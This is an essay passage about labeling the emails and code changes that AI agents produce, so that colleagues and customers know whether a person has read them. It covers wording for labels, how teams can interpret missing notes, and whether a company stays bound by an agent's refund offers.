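AI agents also take many actions that aren't decisions about anyone, such as changing a line of code or emailing a supplier. Staney reports that OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for business customers in December 2026. The agents can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Often nobody reads what such an agent produces before someone else has to rely on it.

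When the label's reader is a colleague, the main risk is that each person relies on the other to have checked the work. A developer has an agent write a change to the company's payment system and assumes that a colleague will read it before it goes live. The colleague sees the developer's name on it and assumes that the developer has already read it. A note such as "An agent wrote this and it passed the automated tests. Priya read the part that handles refunds. Nobody has read the rest" shows the colleague where to start. The note should stay in the code's history, because somebody may need it two years later.

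If a second AI checked the work, the deployer can mention that in the note too. An AI check may be a better safeguard than human review, as it was in Anthropic's test, but it isn't human review, and the European Commission's guidelines don't accept it as such for published text.

Colleagues can also agree on what a missing note means. In a team whose agents write most of the code, it may be simplest to mark only what a person has read and treat everything else as unread. If someone forgets a mark, others will be more careful than they need to be. This doesn't work with strangers. A customer who gets an email signed "Maria Lopez" will probably assume Maria wrote it or at least read it, so the company has to label the emails she hasn't read.

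A stranger who gets an email from a company's AI agent can't do much to check it, but needs to know whether a person will see the reply. The label might read: "An AI agent wrote and sent this for Maria Lopez, who has not read it. To reach her, write 'Maria' in the subject line." The label should not release the company from its promises. If the agent offers a $400 refund, the customer should get it even though nobody approved the offer. A company that finds this too risky can have Maria read every offer above $100 before the agent sends it.

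Readers will probably stop noticing the label if every message carries the full version. A few words, such as "sent by Maria's AI agent", should be enough for confirming a meeting, and the full label can be kept for messages about money, deadlines or disputed facts. Requiring people to disclose how carefully they read each draft would be excessive, since they already skimmed their emails before AI began drafting them. But if Maria pressed "send" without opening the draft, her click wasn't a review, and the customer should get the same label as if the agent had sent the email alone.
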